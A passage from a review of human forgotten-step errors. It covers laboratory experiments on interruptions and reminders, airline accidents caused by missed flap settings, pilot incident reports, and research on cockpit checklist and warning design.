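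These sequence errors included repeated steps as well as skipped ones. During steady work, people skipped steps more often than they repeated them, but just after an interruption they more often repeated the last step. This post-interruption difference was reliable only for the longer interruptions. The tripling therefore applies to sequence errors as a whole, and omissions rose by less. The experimenters also told anyone who scored above 90 per cent in a block to speed up, which affects the absolute error rates.

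The simulation in *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* later reproduced the effects of memory load in the Phaser game and of interruptions in the stock-trading task, along with rates of repeated and skipped steps. But it combines several processes, including spreading activation, deliberate rehearsal and decay, and it was matching existing data, so it does not replace repeating the experiments with new participants.

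### Warnings, redesign and reminders

Byrne and Davis (2006) tested several ways of getting Phaser players to take more care, which is often an employer's first response to a forgotten step. These included praise for good performance, reports of poor performance and retraining. According to Li and colleagues, omissions fell from session to session in every group, but none of these measures reduced them more than practice alone.

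In another group, Byrne and Davis changed the game so that players had to switch off the Tracker before they could complete the main task, and the error disappeared. Ratwani and Trafton accept that redesign works, but note that replacing part of an aircraft's flight management system or a nuclear plant's control panel can mean overhauling the whole system and retraining everyone who uses it. They add that people can still miss other steps because they are tired or distracted.

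Chung and Byrne (2008) added a visual cue to the Phaser game without changing its steps. Some players saw a moving cue just before they had to switch off the Tracker, while others saw a static cue earlier in the task. Li and colleagues report that the moving cue eliminated the error and the static one made no reliable difference. The cues differed in both movement and timing, so this comparison alone cannot show which mattered. The moving cue better fits Reason's criteria for a good reminder, since it was more conspicuous and closer to the step. This experiment is the nearest human evidence for expecting a late reminder to help an agent more than an early one.

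A reminder that appears every time can become irritating, so Ratwani and Trafton tried to show one only when a person was about to forget. They used a formula, developed earlier with a colleague, that predicts an omission from the person's eye movements. It counts fixations, which are brief pauses of the gaze on one spot. Without a term for elapsed time, which did not significantly improve the prediction, the formula is:

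x = 0.12 − 5.7L + 0.63N

Here L is 1 if the person has looked at the button for the final step and 0 if not, and N is the number of fixations since the previous step. The predicted probability of an omission is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If someone has made two fixations and neither was on the button, x is 1.38 and the probability is about 80 per cent. If one of the two was on the button, x is −4.32 and the probability is about 1 per cent. The number of fixations represents the fading of the goal, and a look at the button represents a cue that can revive it.

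Ratwani and Trafton chose 75 per cent as the level at which the computer should step in. This rule, applied afterwards to the recordings from the ship task, caught 15 of 18 omissions and raised 11 false alarms. On the stock-trading task, it caught 25 of 27 omissions but raised 37 false alarms, so about 60 per cent of its warnings would have been unnecessary. One could object that the formula only exploits people's habit of looking at a button before they press it. Ratwani and Trafton answer that people sometimes look at the button and still forget, especially after many fixations. The objection matters less for preventing errors, because a warning that comes in time can be useful whatever makes it accurate.

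In a live test of the method, 15 students did the ship task with an eye-tracking system that put a large red arrow next to the final button whenever the predicted probability of missing that step reached 75 per cent. Another 15 did the task without the arrow. The group without it missed the final step 17 times (9.4 per cent), and the group with it missed the step three times (1.7 per cent). The arrow appeared on 13.9 per cent of final steps. It did not appear in two of the three omissions, and in the third it appeared in time but the student still missed the step.

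The live test shows that the whole system worked for a small group of students, but not how much of the benefit came from predicting errors, because no group saw the arrow on every order or at random. Chung and Byrne's result suggests that an arrow on every order might have worked just as well, in which case the eye tracker mainly made the arrow appear less often. The students with the arrow also knew the computer might point out their next step, which could have made them more alert.

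The last step can matter a great deal in a railway yard, where eye trackers and new control panels are hard to provide. Ratwani and Trafton recount that in January 2005 a crew finished its work for the day and forgot to return a main-line switch to its normal position. A freight train carrying chlorine gas then ran into a standing train, killing nine people.

McDonald (2014), in *A behavioral intervention for reducing post-completion errors in a safety-critical system*, looked for a remedy that needed no new equipment. Twenty-eight students put trains together and took them apart in a simulator, and after each task they had to report the position of the track switches. In one session they received all their assignments at the start. In the other, they had to ask the experimenter for each new assignment. Asking for more work was meant to remind them of the report, because they spoke to the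 same person for both. The students omitted the report on 69 per cent of tasks in the first arrangement and on 24 per cent in the second, a relative reduction of 65 per cent.

The 69 per cent is suspiciously high. Seven students never missed a report in the session without requests, and the other 21 missed about 92 per cent of theirs. Li and colleagues had excluded people who skipped the final step every time, because they might not have known the procedure. Many of McDonald's students may not have known it either, since they had to make the report only once in training to qualify. If so, asking for the next assignment may have shown them that the experimenter expected a report, rather than just reminding them of something they already knew.

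### What these experiments leave out

Reason's explanation of omissions concerns actions so familiar that people perform them while thinking about something else, but participants in the doughnut experiments had only watched a demonstration and filled two or three practice orders. Byrne and Davis found that omissions fall with practice, so these rates probably overstate how often professionals forget any one step, though they may perform that step thousands of times. The UNRAVEL task comes closer to testing expert performance because the students could already spell the word, but the judgements that went with the letters were new to them.

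The stakes were also trivial. Li and colleagues paid participants £6 for taking part, and a missed cleaning only triggered a beep. People who expect no consequences may not try very hard to remember, which would raise the error rate. But a real emergency brings stress and competing demands that the laboratory lacked. We cannot tell from the experiments which matters more.

Experimenters also choose conditions that produce errors. Ratwani and Trafton say the ship task deliberately had a poor interface for this reason. *An Activation-Based Model of Routine Sequence Errors* (2015) presents evidence that a task's spatial layout changes the pattern of sequence errors people make. A figure such as 29.8 per cent therefore applies only to the doughnut machine it was measured on. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable because the people compared used the same screen.

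The interruptions differed from many in working life. They began abruptly, so participants had no interruption lag in which to fix the unfinished goal in mind. After the arithmetic or typing, the original task reappeared on the screen automatically, so participants didn't have to remember to return to it, whereas someone called away from a photocopier may not go back.

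## Forgotten steps in airline cockpits: accidents, incident reports and observation

Unlike students in laboratory experiments, airline pilots follow the same written procedures on thousands of flights, with a second pilot and a checklist to catch what they miss. They still leave steps out, and investigators can sometimes use voice recordings and wreckage to reconstruct an omission almost second by second.

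### Delta Flight 1141

On the morning of 31 August 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727 with 101 passengers and a crew of seven, left its gate at Dallas-Fort Worth on time for Salt Lake City. To climb at takeoff speed, a large aircraft needs extra lift from its flaps and slats, movable panels on the rear and front edges of the wings. Pilots routinely extend them before takeoff, but this crew did not.

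The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents in the US. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989), the plane's departure was delayed, so the captain shut down one of its three engines to save fuel. The crew talked while they waited. Investigators cut more than ten minutes of conversation from the published transcript because it had nothing to do with the flight. Some of it was with a flight attendant, and a Los Angeles Times news item, *The Nation* (1988), reported that this chat lasted 13 minutes and broke federal regulations.

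At 8:57 the plane was fourth in line. The attendant left the cockpit, the crew restarted the engine, and the second officer read out the last part of the taxi checklist. When he called "Flaps", the first officer replied, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light", meaning that the inboard and outboard flaps were both at 15 degrees and a light showed the slats were out. In fact the flaps and slats were not set for takeoff. At 8:58:38 the controller told the crew to pass the planes ahead and take up position on the runway, and 39 seconds later cleared them to take off.

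Dismukes (2007), in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, describes the crew rushing to finish their preparations and places the first officer's reply after this sudden instruction. But the NTSB's narrative mentions the reply before the instruction and gives no exact time for the reply. If the NTSB's order is right, the rush cannot explain the wrong answer. It may not explain the original omission either. Crews at many airlines set the flaps just after starting the engines, and if that was the routine here, the pilots had missed the step some 20 minutes earlier.

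Two signals could still have alerted them. A horn should have sounded when the pilots pushed the throttles forward with the flaps up, but it did not. Mechanics had found the horn weak and intermittent on 11 August and replaced the warning unit. The old unit worked on a test bench once they had cleaned its contacts, so the fault may have been elsewhere in the system. The other signal was a light on the second officer's panel. It shows that the system that automatically shuts off the air conditioning after an engine failure is ready, and it comes on only if the inboard flaps are extended and other conditions are met. The second officer saw that the light stayed dark, but he did not tell the captain because the flight did not require that system.

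The plane was in the air for about 22 seconds. It hit an antenna 1,000 feet beyond the runway, came down and caught fire, and 12 passengers and two flight attendants died. The pilots survived, and the captain told investigators that "everything was routine" until he raised the nose. Investigators found the flap control in the up position, and nothing on the cockpit recording sounded like the flap lever moving.

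The NTSB named two probable causes: the inadequate "cockpit discipline" of the captain and first officer, and the failure of the warning system. It also faulted Delta for being slow to revise its procedures, checklists and training after rapid growth and a merger, and the federal regulator for not making Delta correct known problems. The board voted 4 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times (*The Nation*, 1989).

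Dismukes, a researcher at NASA, attributes the same accident to a memory lapse by highly experienced people. The captain had flown the 727 as captain for nine years, and the instructor who had tested him a month earlier called his performance "text book". Both explanations could be right, since idle talk may distract people from a step they would otherwise remember. But the remedies differ, because stricter enforcement of the rules might stop the talk, while a memory lapse calls for better cues. We can't tell from this accident which mattered more, because other crews have presumably chatted in long queues and still set their flaps, and nobody investigates those flights.

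### Detroit and Madrid

A year before the Dallas accident, on 16 August 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 made the same omission at Detroit. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) describes the other demands on them during the taxi. Their paperwork assumed a different runway, so the first officer had to look up whether the plane was light enough to use the new one, the shortest of the three available. He repeated the ground controller's instruction without the radio frequency it contained, and he did not change the radio. The captain then missed a turn.

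The crew had time to check the flaps before takeoff, but neither pilot did. The controller told them to line up and expect a three-minute wait, and cleared them for takeoff almost two minutes later. The plane lifted off near the end of the runway and hit a light pole, and 156 people died, two of them on the ground. The only survivor on board was a four-year-old child. The NTSB concluded that the crew had failed to use the taxi checklist. The takeoff warning had no electrical power, and investigators could not find out why.

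The flaps and slats were both retracted, according to the findings in the NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), but two Northwest first officers who watched from other planes remembered seeing the flaps out. One of them told investigators that "the flaps were extended, which is normal". A passenger on the Dallas flight also thought that the flaps were partly down. People who know how a plane normally looks at takeoff can apparently remember seeing it that way even when it looked different, and a pilot who answers a checklist from expectation makes a similar error.

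Pilots who had flown with the captain at Detroit said that he always used the checklist, and one called him a "by-the-book pilot", according to ClickOnDetroit's *37 years later flight 255 crashes after takeoff from Detroit Metro Airport* (2024). Their account makes habitual carelessness a less convincing explanation, though colleagues may speak generously of a man who has just died.

On 20 August 2008, an MD-82, the same type as the Detroit plane, took off at Madrid without its flaps set, and the warning did not sound. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, compare this accident with those at Dallas and Detroit, where the same combination occurred.

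### Five accidents in 27

Between 1987 and 2001, the United States had 27 major airline accidents in which the NTSB found crew error to be a cause or a contributing factor. Dismukes judged that accidentally omitting a normal step was central to five of them, including those at Dallas and Detroit.

The other three involved less familiar equipment. Dismukes's *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* describes a crew at LaGuardia in 1994 who did not switch on the heating for the sensors that measure airspeed. The readings went wrong, the crew abandoned the takeoff at high speed, and the plane ran off the runway. At Houston in 1996, a crew did not set the hydraulic pumps to high, so the landing gear did not come down. At Little Rock in 1999, a crew did not arm the spoilers, wing panels that help slow a plane after landing. Because of this and other errors, the plane could not stop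 in time on the wet runway.

All five crews forgot a step they had carried out on thousands of earlier flights. In each case the other pilot did not notice the omission, and the crew did not discover it through the checklist. Dismukes also points out that all five steps were habitual, unlike the tasks in most laboratory research on prospective memory.

Five of the 27 crew-error accidents is about 19 per cent, but this share does not show how often pilots forget steps, because an omission is counted only if it is dangerous and everything meant to catch it fails. The numbers are also small. If Dismukes had classified one accident differently, the share would have been 15 or 22 per cent.

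### What pilots report about themselves

Most forgotten steps do not end in an accident. *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, by Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, examines some of these using the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of incidents that pilots and others report voluntarily. The researchers read 1,299 reports, a random fifth of those about airline operations submitted in 2001, and identified 105 memory errors. Pilots made 75 of these, and controllers or maintenance staff made the rest. All but one of the pilots' errors were failures of prospective memory. In the one retrospective failure, a crew remembered the clearance given to another plane instead of their own.

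Expertise may account for part of this lopsided result. An experienced pilot is unlikely to forget how to lower the landing gear, and details such as radio frequencies are printed on charts in the cockpit. Knowing how to do something helps less with remembering to do it at the right moment.

The reporting system could also produce this result. A pilot who files a report gains immunity from prosecution for the error, so pilots have most reason to report errors that might get them into trouble. A controller may notice a plane that flies through its assigned altitude, but a pilot who forgets a frequency can look it up and has nothing to report. Dismukes therefore concludes only that prospective errors are more frequent, more consequential or more memorable than retrospective ones, and we cannot tell which from the reports.

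The definition of prospective memory matters less. Some psychologists would exclude cases in which a pilot carried out a habitual action instead of the intended one, because the pilot did recall an intention, only the wrong one. Nowinski and colleagues put 14 reports in that group. Excluding them would still leave 60 prospective failures out of 61.

The most useful reports are probably the 13 about landing without clearance. Normally, the controller handling the approach tells the crew to switch immediately to the tower's frequency, and the tower then clears them to land. Sometimes the controller tells them to switch later, at a particular point on the approach. Dismukes and Nowinski, in *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, note that 12 of the 13 incidents followed an instruction to switch later. The crew heard the instruction too early to act on it, and nothing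 as noticeable reminded them when the time came. Many discovered the error just after landing, when they tried to switch to the ground controller's frequency and found the radio still set to approach.

The strength of this evidence against the delay depends on how often controllers delay the instruction, which we cannot tell from the reports. If controllers delayed the switch on one approach in ten, 12 incidents against one would mean that the delay made a landing without clearance about 108 times as likely. If they delayed it on half of all approaches, the delay would make such a landing 12 times as likely. Both calculations assume that pilots report the two kinds of incident equally often, but pilots may be more likely to report an incident when they can point to an unusual instruction.

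### Ordinary flights and five risky situations

Accident and incident reports do not show what pilots normally have to remember, so Dismukes and two colleagues studied routine Boeing 737 flights. One sat behind the pilots and took notes on 60 flights by 36 crews from two major airlines. The other two took part in simulator training for first officers, and the group also analysed the airlines' operating manuals. According to Dismukes and Berman, the manuals describe the work as a predictable sequence under the pilots' control, but real crews had to deal with interruptions, overlapping tasks and steps out of order.

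The observations showed what pilots were doing when they had something to remember, but included too few memory errors to analyse, so this study cannot provide an error rate. (A separate study of checklist use, also covering 60 flights, did count errors.) For each accident or incident in which a pilot had forgotten a task, the researchers then asked what else the pilot was doing, whether the forgotten task was habitual, and whether its usual cues were present. They identified five situations that make demands on prospective memory.

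**Episodic tasks** are tasks that pilots do not habitually do at a particular point in a flight. A controller may ask a crew descending through 15,000 feet to report when they pass 10,000 feet, perhaps five minutes later. Only the altimeter shows when they get there, and other work may keep them from looking at it. In one incident report, a pilot who had to switch off two fuel pumps in time started a clock as a reminder, but did not look at it until the tank had reached zero. The clock had no alarm, so it was not conspicuous in Reason's sense.

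Everyday reminders fail in similar ways. Dismukes's group had eight people keep a diary of their intentions for a week. In 22 cases, the person had chosen a specific cue as a reminder, but they came across the cue in only 14 cases and remembered the task in eight. More often, people remembered because they noticed something they had not planned to use as a reminder. All eight knew the research on prospective memory, which may have influenced what they recorded.

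Habitual tasks are usually safe because each step prompts the next. Preparing a large aircraft for departure takes about a hundred steps, and pilots do not plan each one. They can forget a step when its usual cue is missing. One airline captain used to lower the landing gear of his private plane when he saw the runway pass under the wing. One day he flew straight in to land, so the runway never passed under the wing, and he landed with the gear up. Airline crews face a similar risk when slush on the taxiway makes them wait until the end of the taxi to extend the flaps. Without the cues that come just after starting the engines, they may not realize that they now have to remember the step deliberately.

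**Atypical actions substituted for habitual ones** lead to the same kind of error Norman made when he went home without buying fish. Suppose crews leaving a certain airport always turn to a heading of 300 degrees, and a controller assigns 330 instead. The pilots must remember the new instruction and stop themselves from turning to the usual heading. In a real case, a crew accepted a change of route but stayed on the airway they flew three or four times a week. The familiar surroundings prompted the usual action, and nothing in the cockpit reminded them of the change.

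**Interrupted tasks** are common at the gate, where flight attendants, mechanics and gate agents all need the pilots' attention. After an interruption, pilots often go on to the next task instead of finishing the one they left. Dismukes suggests that false memory may be part of the reason. A pilot who has set the same switches thousands of times may mistake an earlier occasion for this one, or remember starting the task and assume it was finished. The instruments often give no obvious sign that the task is incomplete. The same confusion could help explain the landings without clearance, since the crew had clearance by that stage of nearly every other flight.

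**Interleaving tasks and monitoring** means regularly breaking off from one job to check on another. In one report, an instrument that guides the pilots' flying failed shortly after takeoff, and the plane flew through its assigned altitude while the first officer was looking for a switch. Such lapses also happen when pilots have enough time for both jobs. In a simulator study, pilots scanned for other aircraft much more often after some appeared that might conflict with their path, but within minutes of the last one they were scanning almost as little as before. Dismukes and his colleagues suspect that it is hard to keep checking when the checks repeatedly reveal nothing new.

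Nowinski and colleagues sorted the 74 prospective failures into four similar but not identical groups. They attributed 27 to missing cues, 19 to poor monitoring, 14 to habit and 14 to intentions that the pilots had not formed clearly enough. Many reports involved several factors, and two of the researchers chose the one that seemed most influential, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### Testing one cause at a time

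Dismukes calls his explanations speculative because field studies cannot reveal the mental processes behind an error. At Detroit, the runway change, the missed turn and the radio problem all came within a few minutes, and no investigator could rerun the taxi without one of them to isolate its effect. Dismukes and Rahul Dodhia therefore studied one of the five situations, the interrupted task, in the laboratory.

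Participants answered blocks of questions like those in an American college entrance exam. Occasionally, a different block suddenly replaced the one they were working on. After finishing it, they had to remember to press a key to return to the unfinished block, or the next block would begin. The doughnut and ship experiments did not test whether people remembered to return to an interrupted task. The researchers varied what appeared on the screen before and after the interruption.

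| What participants saw | Share of interrupted blocks they returned to |
|---|---|
| No help | 48 per cent |
| A 4-second message at the start of the interruption, asking them to return | 65 per cent |
| A blank screen for 4 seconds at the start | 65 per cent |
| A countdown of 8 to 12 seconds after the interruption | 88 per cent |

Asking people to return worked no better than a blank screen of the same length, so the extra time seems to have helped more than the words. The countdown after the interruption helped more than either. In another experiment, adding "End of interruption" to the screen after the interrupting block raised how often people returned from 52 to 88 per cent, even though the message didn't mention going back. Participants who forgot could afterwards describe the instructions correctly, so they had not misunderstood the task.

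These results support the idea that people forget to resume a task partly because they have to attend to the next one too soon. They do not show that a pause would be enough in a cockpit. Participants had been told to expect interruptions and to return to the task after each one, whereas a pilot who falsely remembers setting the flaps has no reason to go back. The Detroit crew had almost two minutes on the runway, many times longer than the countdown, and still took off with the flaps up.

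## Checklists and warning systems in aviation

At Dallas and Detroit, the crews' checklists included the flaps, and a warning should have sounded when the pilots tried to take off without extending them. Neither safeguard worked, although pilots had been using written checklists for half a century.

In October 1935, Boeing's prototype bomber, the Model 299, crashed on a test flight in Ohio because its crew had not released a lock that kept the tail controls from moving while the plane was parked. Army pilots then drew up short lists of items to confirm at set points in a flight, and airlines later adopted the practice. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) mentions earlier checklists, from 1920, that advised American military pilots not to trust any altitude instrument.

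### How a cockpit checklist works

Before each stage of a flight, pilots have to set switches, levers and dials. At most airlines they first do this from memory, moving across the panels in a practised order called a flow. Then one pilot reads an item aloud from the checklist (the challenge), and the other looks at the control or instrument and says what state it is in (the response). The first pilot looks at it too. For "landing gear", the response is "down, three green", meaning three green lights show that the wheels are locked in place.

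This method, called flow-then-check, gives the crew two extra chances to find a missing step, because the list repeats work already done and a second person confirms the answer. In the other main method, read-and-do, one pilot reads out an item and the other does it before they move on. Degani and Wiener point out that this removes the protection of repeating the work. If an interruption makes the crew skip a line, they probably won't have already done that step from memory. Airlines use read-and-do mostly for emergencies, which crews rarely face.

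Someone also has to remember to start the checklist. The flying pilot or the captain calls for it, and many pilots rely on cues such as the doors closing (for the before-start list) or the plane passing 18,000 feet (for the descent list). At Detroit, the crew were still dealing with the runway change when they passed the part of the airport where Northwest pilots normally ran the taxi list.

American regulations require a checklist to include every item that the crew must check for safety, but airlines interpret this differently. Between engine start and takeoff, one airline's list for the Boeing 757 had 50 items and another's had 13. Boeing recommended listing only steps whose omission would directly harm the flight, and leaving out anything the plane's alerting system would announce. The argument for a longer list is that a crew can miss an unlisted step without anyone noticing. The argument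 against it is that pilots on short routes may run their lists up to ten times a day, and are tempted to hurry through a long one or skip it.

Estimates that Swain and Guttman made for nuclear power plants give some idea of what length can cost. They put the chance of missing any one item at 1 in 100 on a list with no way of ticking items off, and at 3 in 1,000 on a list with one. If misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one item is:

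| Length of list | No ticking off | Ticking off |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 39 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 13 items | 12 per cent | 4 per cent |

These rates were not measured on pilots, and a pilot who misses a checklist line has usually already done the step during the flow. The short checklist also does not catch omissions among the 37 items it leaves out.

### Degani and Wiener's study and design rules

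Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, about 140 hours in all, without telling the crews exactly what they were studying. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They did not calculate error rates, so the study is most useful as a description of how pilots used their checklists.

Some pilots took out the card at night but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot and recited the list from memory. Some called out several items at once and got several answers back together. Of the six 757 crews that Degani observed, two each skipped the in-flight lists entirely on one leg. Both legs were short, came after a long flight, and were the last of the day. In both cases the first officer was flying and did not object.

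The report ends with 16 guidelines, and one of the most important is to put critical items near the top of a checklist. Pilots usually call for a list at a quiet moment, so they are most likely to complete the first item, and the chance of an interruption grows as they work down. On Flight 1141, the flaps item was in the last part of the taxi list. Degani and Wiener say this guideline should usually override their guidelines about order when the two conflict.

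A response should also give the item's actual state or value, because pilots can say "set" or "checked" without looking. One tired crew had left the landing speed from their previous flight in the autopilot, answered "checked and set", and noticed the mistake only during the takeoff roll.

Checklist items should follow the layout of the cockpit, ideally from top to bottom, so that the movement of their eyes and hands helps pilots remember the sequence and find their place after an interruption. The order should also fit what is happening outside the plane. A crew in Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived, deferred it, and took off without enough fuel, which they discovered about ten minutes into the flight. According to the incident report, the fuel was not yet on board when crews reached that item in about 75 per cent of the company's departures from Denver, so they regularly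 had to remember to return to it.

Designers should divide long lists into groups, since some aircraft had 76 items on the list before the first engine start of the day. Pilots should end each list by saying "complete", because with a paper card the other pilot has no other way to know it is finished. They should do the taxi list near the gate. One captain who was checking items while taxiing thought he was approaching a taxiway and stopped just short of a runway where another plane was taking off.

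Degani and Wiener recommend repeating a checklist item only if it is critical and likely to change, such as the flap setting after a change of runway. Too much repetition makes crews take the whole list less seriously, and unnecessary items can do the same. After two 757s landed with flight attendants still standing, a government inspector required the airline's pilots to manually operate a sign that had been automatic, and added it to the landing checklist. This gave pilots another task at one of the busiest points of the flight.

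These rules draw on observation, incident reports and general psychology, and Degani and Wiener did not test whether checklists that follow them reduce omissions. Many airlines changed their checklists in response to this work. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) thought checklist design had improved considerably, but noted that few studies had tested the assumptions behind it.

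### Sixty flights at three airlines

Between 2005 and 2008, Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights from the cockpit and recorded every deviation from the airlines' manuals that he could see, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of one to 38. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring (keeping track of the plane and of the other pilot's actions), and 314 involved the primary procedures for operating the plane.

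| Deviation in checklist use or monitoring | Number | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Did a flow-then-check list as read-and-do | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without properly looking | 43 | 7 |
| Omitted an item, or did it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 | 10 |
| Made a required callout late or not at all | 211 | 12 |
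| Omitted a required verification | 113 | 1 |
| Did not monitor the plane's state or position | 67 | 9 |

Many of these were not omission errors in the sense used here. The third row, for example, includes pilots who used the wrong words or did not say "complete". The first row matters more than it may seem to, because a flow can include checks that the list does not repeat. One airline's descent flow included a scan of the flight instruments for signs of failure, which was not on the list. A pilot who went straight to the list left out the scan, and no later step would have caught the omission. Most crews went straight to that list, which suggests that the procedure did not suit the conditions they worked in.

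Most of the missed callouts were those due 1,000 feet before the plane reaches its assigned altitude. A chime sounds at about the same moment, and pilots often made the callout only after hearing it, or not at all. Berman and Dismukes (2010) accept in *Designing a Better Error Trap* that a busy pilot may sometimes be right to deal with a radio message first.

Only 161 of the 899 deviations (18 per cent) were caught. The two pilots caught 129 (about 14 per cent of all deviations), air traffic controllers 17, Berman 11, and flight attendants and aircraft systems two each. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9 per cent of the flying pilot's deviations, but first officers caught only 12.1 per cent.

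Berman could not tell whether the other pilot had missed a deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet. In earlier simulator research, the most common reason pilots gave for not speaking up was that the error seemed too minor. The crews may therefore have noticed more errors than the overall figure suggests. Wrong system settings are a fairer test because they are more clearly errors. Someone caught 32 of the 62 setting errors, but the other 30 went uncorrected.

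Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at "well under one percent" of opportunities, but that figure depends on what counts as an opportunity. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses. If each counts as one opportunity, 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be an error rate of about 1.6 per cent. The rate falls below 1 per cent only if each item counts as several opportunities for error, which is how Dismukes and Berman count them.

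No second observer checked Berman's judgements, and the crews knew the purpose of his visit, which may have made them more careful. Crews with more deviations before takeoff also tended to have more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), so the differences between flights probably reflect habits as well as circumstances. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 per cent of the deviations had no visible consequence, which is reassuring about safety but also means that a pilot whose checking becomes careless will seldom see any sign of it.

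### Looking without seeing

On one of the 60 flights, the first officer asked about the air supply from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The captain looked at the switch and answered "On", but it was off. Dismukes and Berman call this looking without seeing. The pilot looks at the control but perceives the position he expects, because he remembers setting it a moment ago or has found it there on thousands of earlier flights. They say the eyes must rest on an item for about 300 milliseconds to take it in properly, so a hurried glance makes this error more likely.

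Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a wrongly set item, seen it as correct and answered accordingly. Other pilots may answer from memory without looking, but an observer behind them would find it hard to tell the two apart. Berman judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, so the 43 cases in the second row of the table may include both.

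Looking without seeing weakens the main argument for checking twice. Suppose a pilot misses a step in the flow once in 100 flights, and the checklist fails to catch one in 100 of these omissions. If the two failures are independent, an omission survives once in 10,000 flights. But if the expectation that caused the omission also misleads the pilot during half of the checks that follow, an omission survives once in 200 flights. A second pilot helps only to the extent that their expectations differ, and both pilots have usually seen the same switch in the same position many times.

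Dismukes and Berman recommend that pilots point at each item as they call it out, as one first officer did with the overhead panel, because this slows the check and directs both pilots' eyes to the same place. Degani and Wiener had also recommended touching the controls. Telling pilots to be careful is less promising, because a pilot who sees what he expects already thinks he has checked.

### Electronic checklists

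A paper card doesn't mark the crew's place or keep track of skipped items. Before computers, some planes had panels with a sliding cover or a lighted switch for each item, so only unfinished items stayed visible. An electronic checklist does the same on a screen. In simpler versions, the pilots mark each item as done, while more advanced ones also sense the position of some controls. In one manufacturer's version, items already set correctly appear in green and open ones in white, so the crew can go straight to what remains. Newer designs move a postponed item to a later list and alert the crew if they enter the next phase of flight with a list unfinished. Both features would have helped the Denver crew.

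Sensors should help most when a pilot looks at a switch without seeing its actual position, because a sensor registers the position whatever the pilot expects. They are less useful when the position is plausible but wrong for the day's conditions. One crew agreed that hot weather and a heavy load required flaps at 5 degrees, but both pilots then set everything for the usual 1 degree and confirmed it on the checklist. One of them realized the mistake halfway down the runway. A sensor that only confirmed the flaps were at 1 degree would have reinforced the mistake.

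In a flight simulator study by Rouse, Rouse and Hammer (1982), crews made significantly fewer errors with a computerized checklist that could sense the plane's state than with a paper one, though they took longer. Dismukes and Berman call electronic checklists a substantial advance and cite Boorman's 2001 analysis of airline accidents. Any estimate based on past accidents requires judging what each crew would have done with a different list. That judgement is fairly safe when a crew lost its place, but much less safe when it never called for the list or misread an instrument. Berman's flights could not settle whether electronic checklists are better, because only one was on a plane with an electronic checklist.

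Pilots may also come to trust the automatic part too much. One crew took off with two doors open after a pilot cleared the warning messages from the screen during a routine test. He believed any message still relevant would come back automatically, and an informal survey suggested his colleagues did too. In a later simulator study of automated flight controls, experienced pilots often failed to notice when the automation changed mode. That study did not test checklists, but it gives reason to doubt that pilots will keep checking items the computer normally handles. Dismukes and Berman worry that crews will do the flow less thoroughly if they know the screen will show what is missing.

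### Warnings and interlocks

A configuration warning sounds when pilots try to take off with a critical control set incorrectly. It covers only a few items, but it does not depend on anyone remembering to check them. After his airline was taken over, one captain could not complete the new company's taxi checklist while taxiing on one engine, and he never returned to it. As he advanced the throttles, a recorded voice called out "flaps/slats". Dismukes and Berman mention many similar reports of pilots abandoning takeoffs because of a warning.

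These successes come from voluntary reports, while the failures at Dallas, Detroit and Madrid come from accident investigations, so the two cannot be combined into a success rate. The failures do show that a warning can fail without the crew knowing, and the pilots then take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

A warning can also work and be misunderstood. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurization system on manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it that way. The crew missed the setting in their preflight work and on two later checklists. As the cabin lost pressure, a horn sounded, but the pilots apparently mistook it for the takeoff warning, which used the same horn. They kept climbing until they passed out. The plane flew on under automatic control until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died. The last defence depended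 on the pilots recognizing what the horn meant at a height where lack of oxygen was starting to affect their thinking.

An interlock would remove that dependence by making takeoff impossible until the flaps were set, much as Byrne and Davis eliminated the forgotten Tracker step by redesigning their game. The takeoff warnings on these planes left the decision to the pilots. That is probably sensible, since a faulty interlock could take away power at a dangerous moment, but a crew can still reach the runway with a step forgotten. Some checklist devices contain a limited interlock. Most of the computerized ones that Degani and Wiener describe would not open the next list until the crew had dealt with skipped items. This keeps a crew from forgetting a skipped item, but not from marking an item done when it isn't.

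### Have checklists reduced omissions?

Checklists clearly catch some errors. On one of Berman's flights, the captain had not tuned his radio to the landing system, and the crew discovered this when they reached that item on the approach checklist. But nobody knows how many omissions checklists prevent. Flying has become much safer in the decades that airlines have used them, but engines, automation, training and collision warnings also improved in that time. No one has run a controlled trial of flying with and without a checklist, and an American airline could not legally take part in one, because regulations require its crews to use an approved checklist. The experiments with computerized checklists compared them with paper ones, so they don't show how many omissions paper checklists prevent.

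Accident figures cannot show how well checks work. The NTSB found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 per cent of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years, but this figure, like Dismukes's count of accidents involving forgotten steps, leaves out the flights on which a check worked. Berman's observations come closer to measuring how well checks work. About half of the system errors he saw were corrected, but that half includes errors that someone noticed without using a checklist, and he observed no flights without a checklist for comparison.

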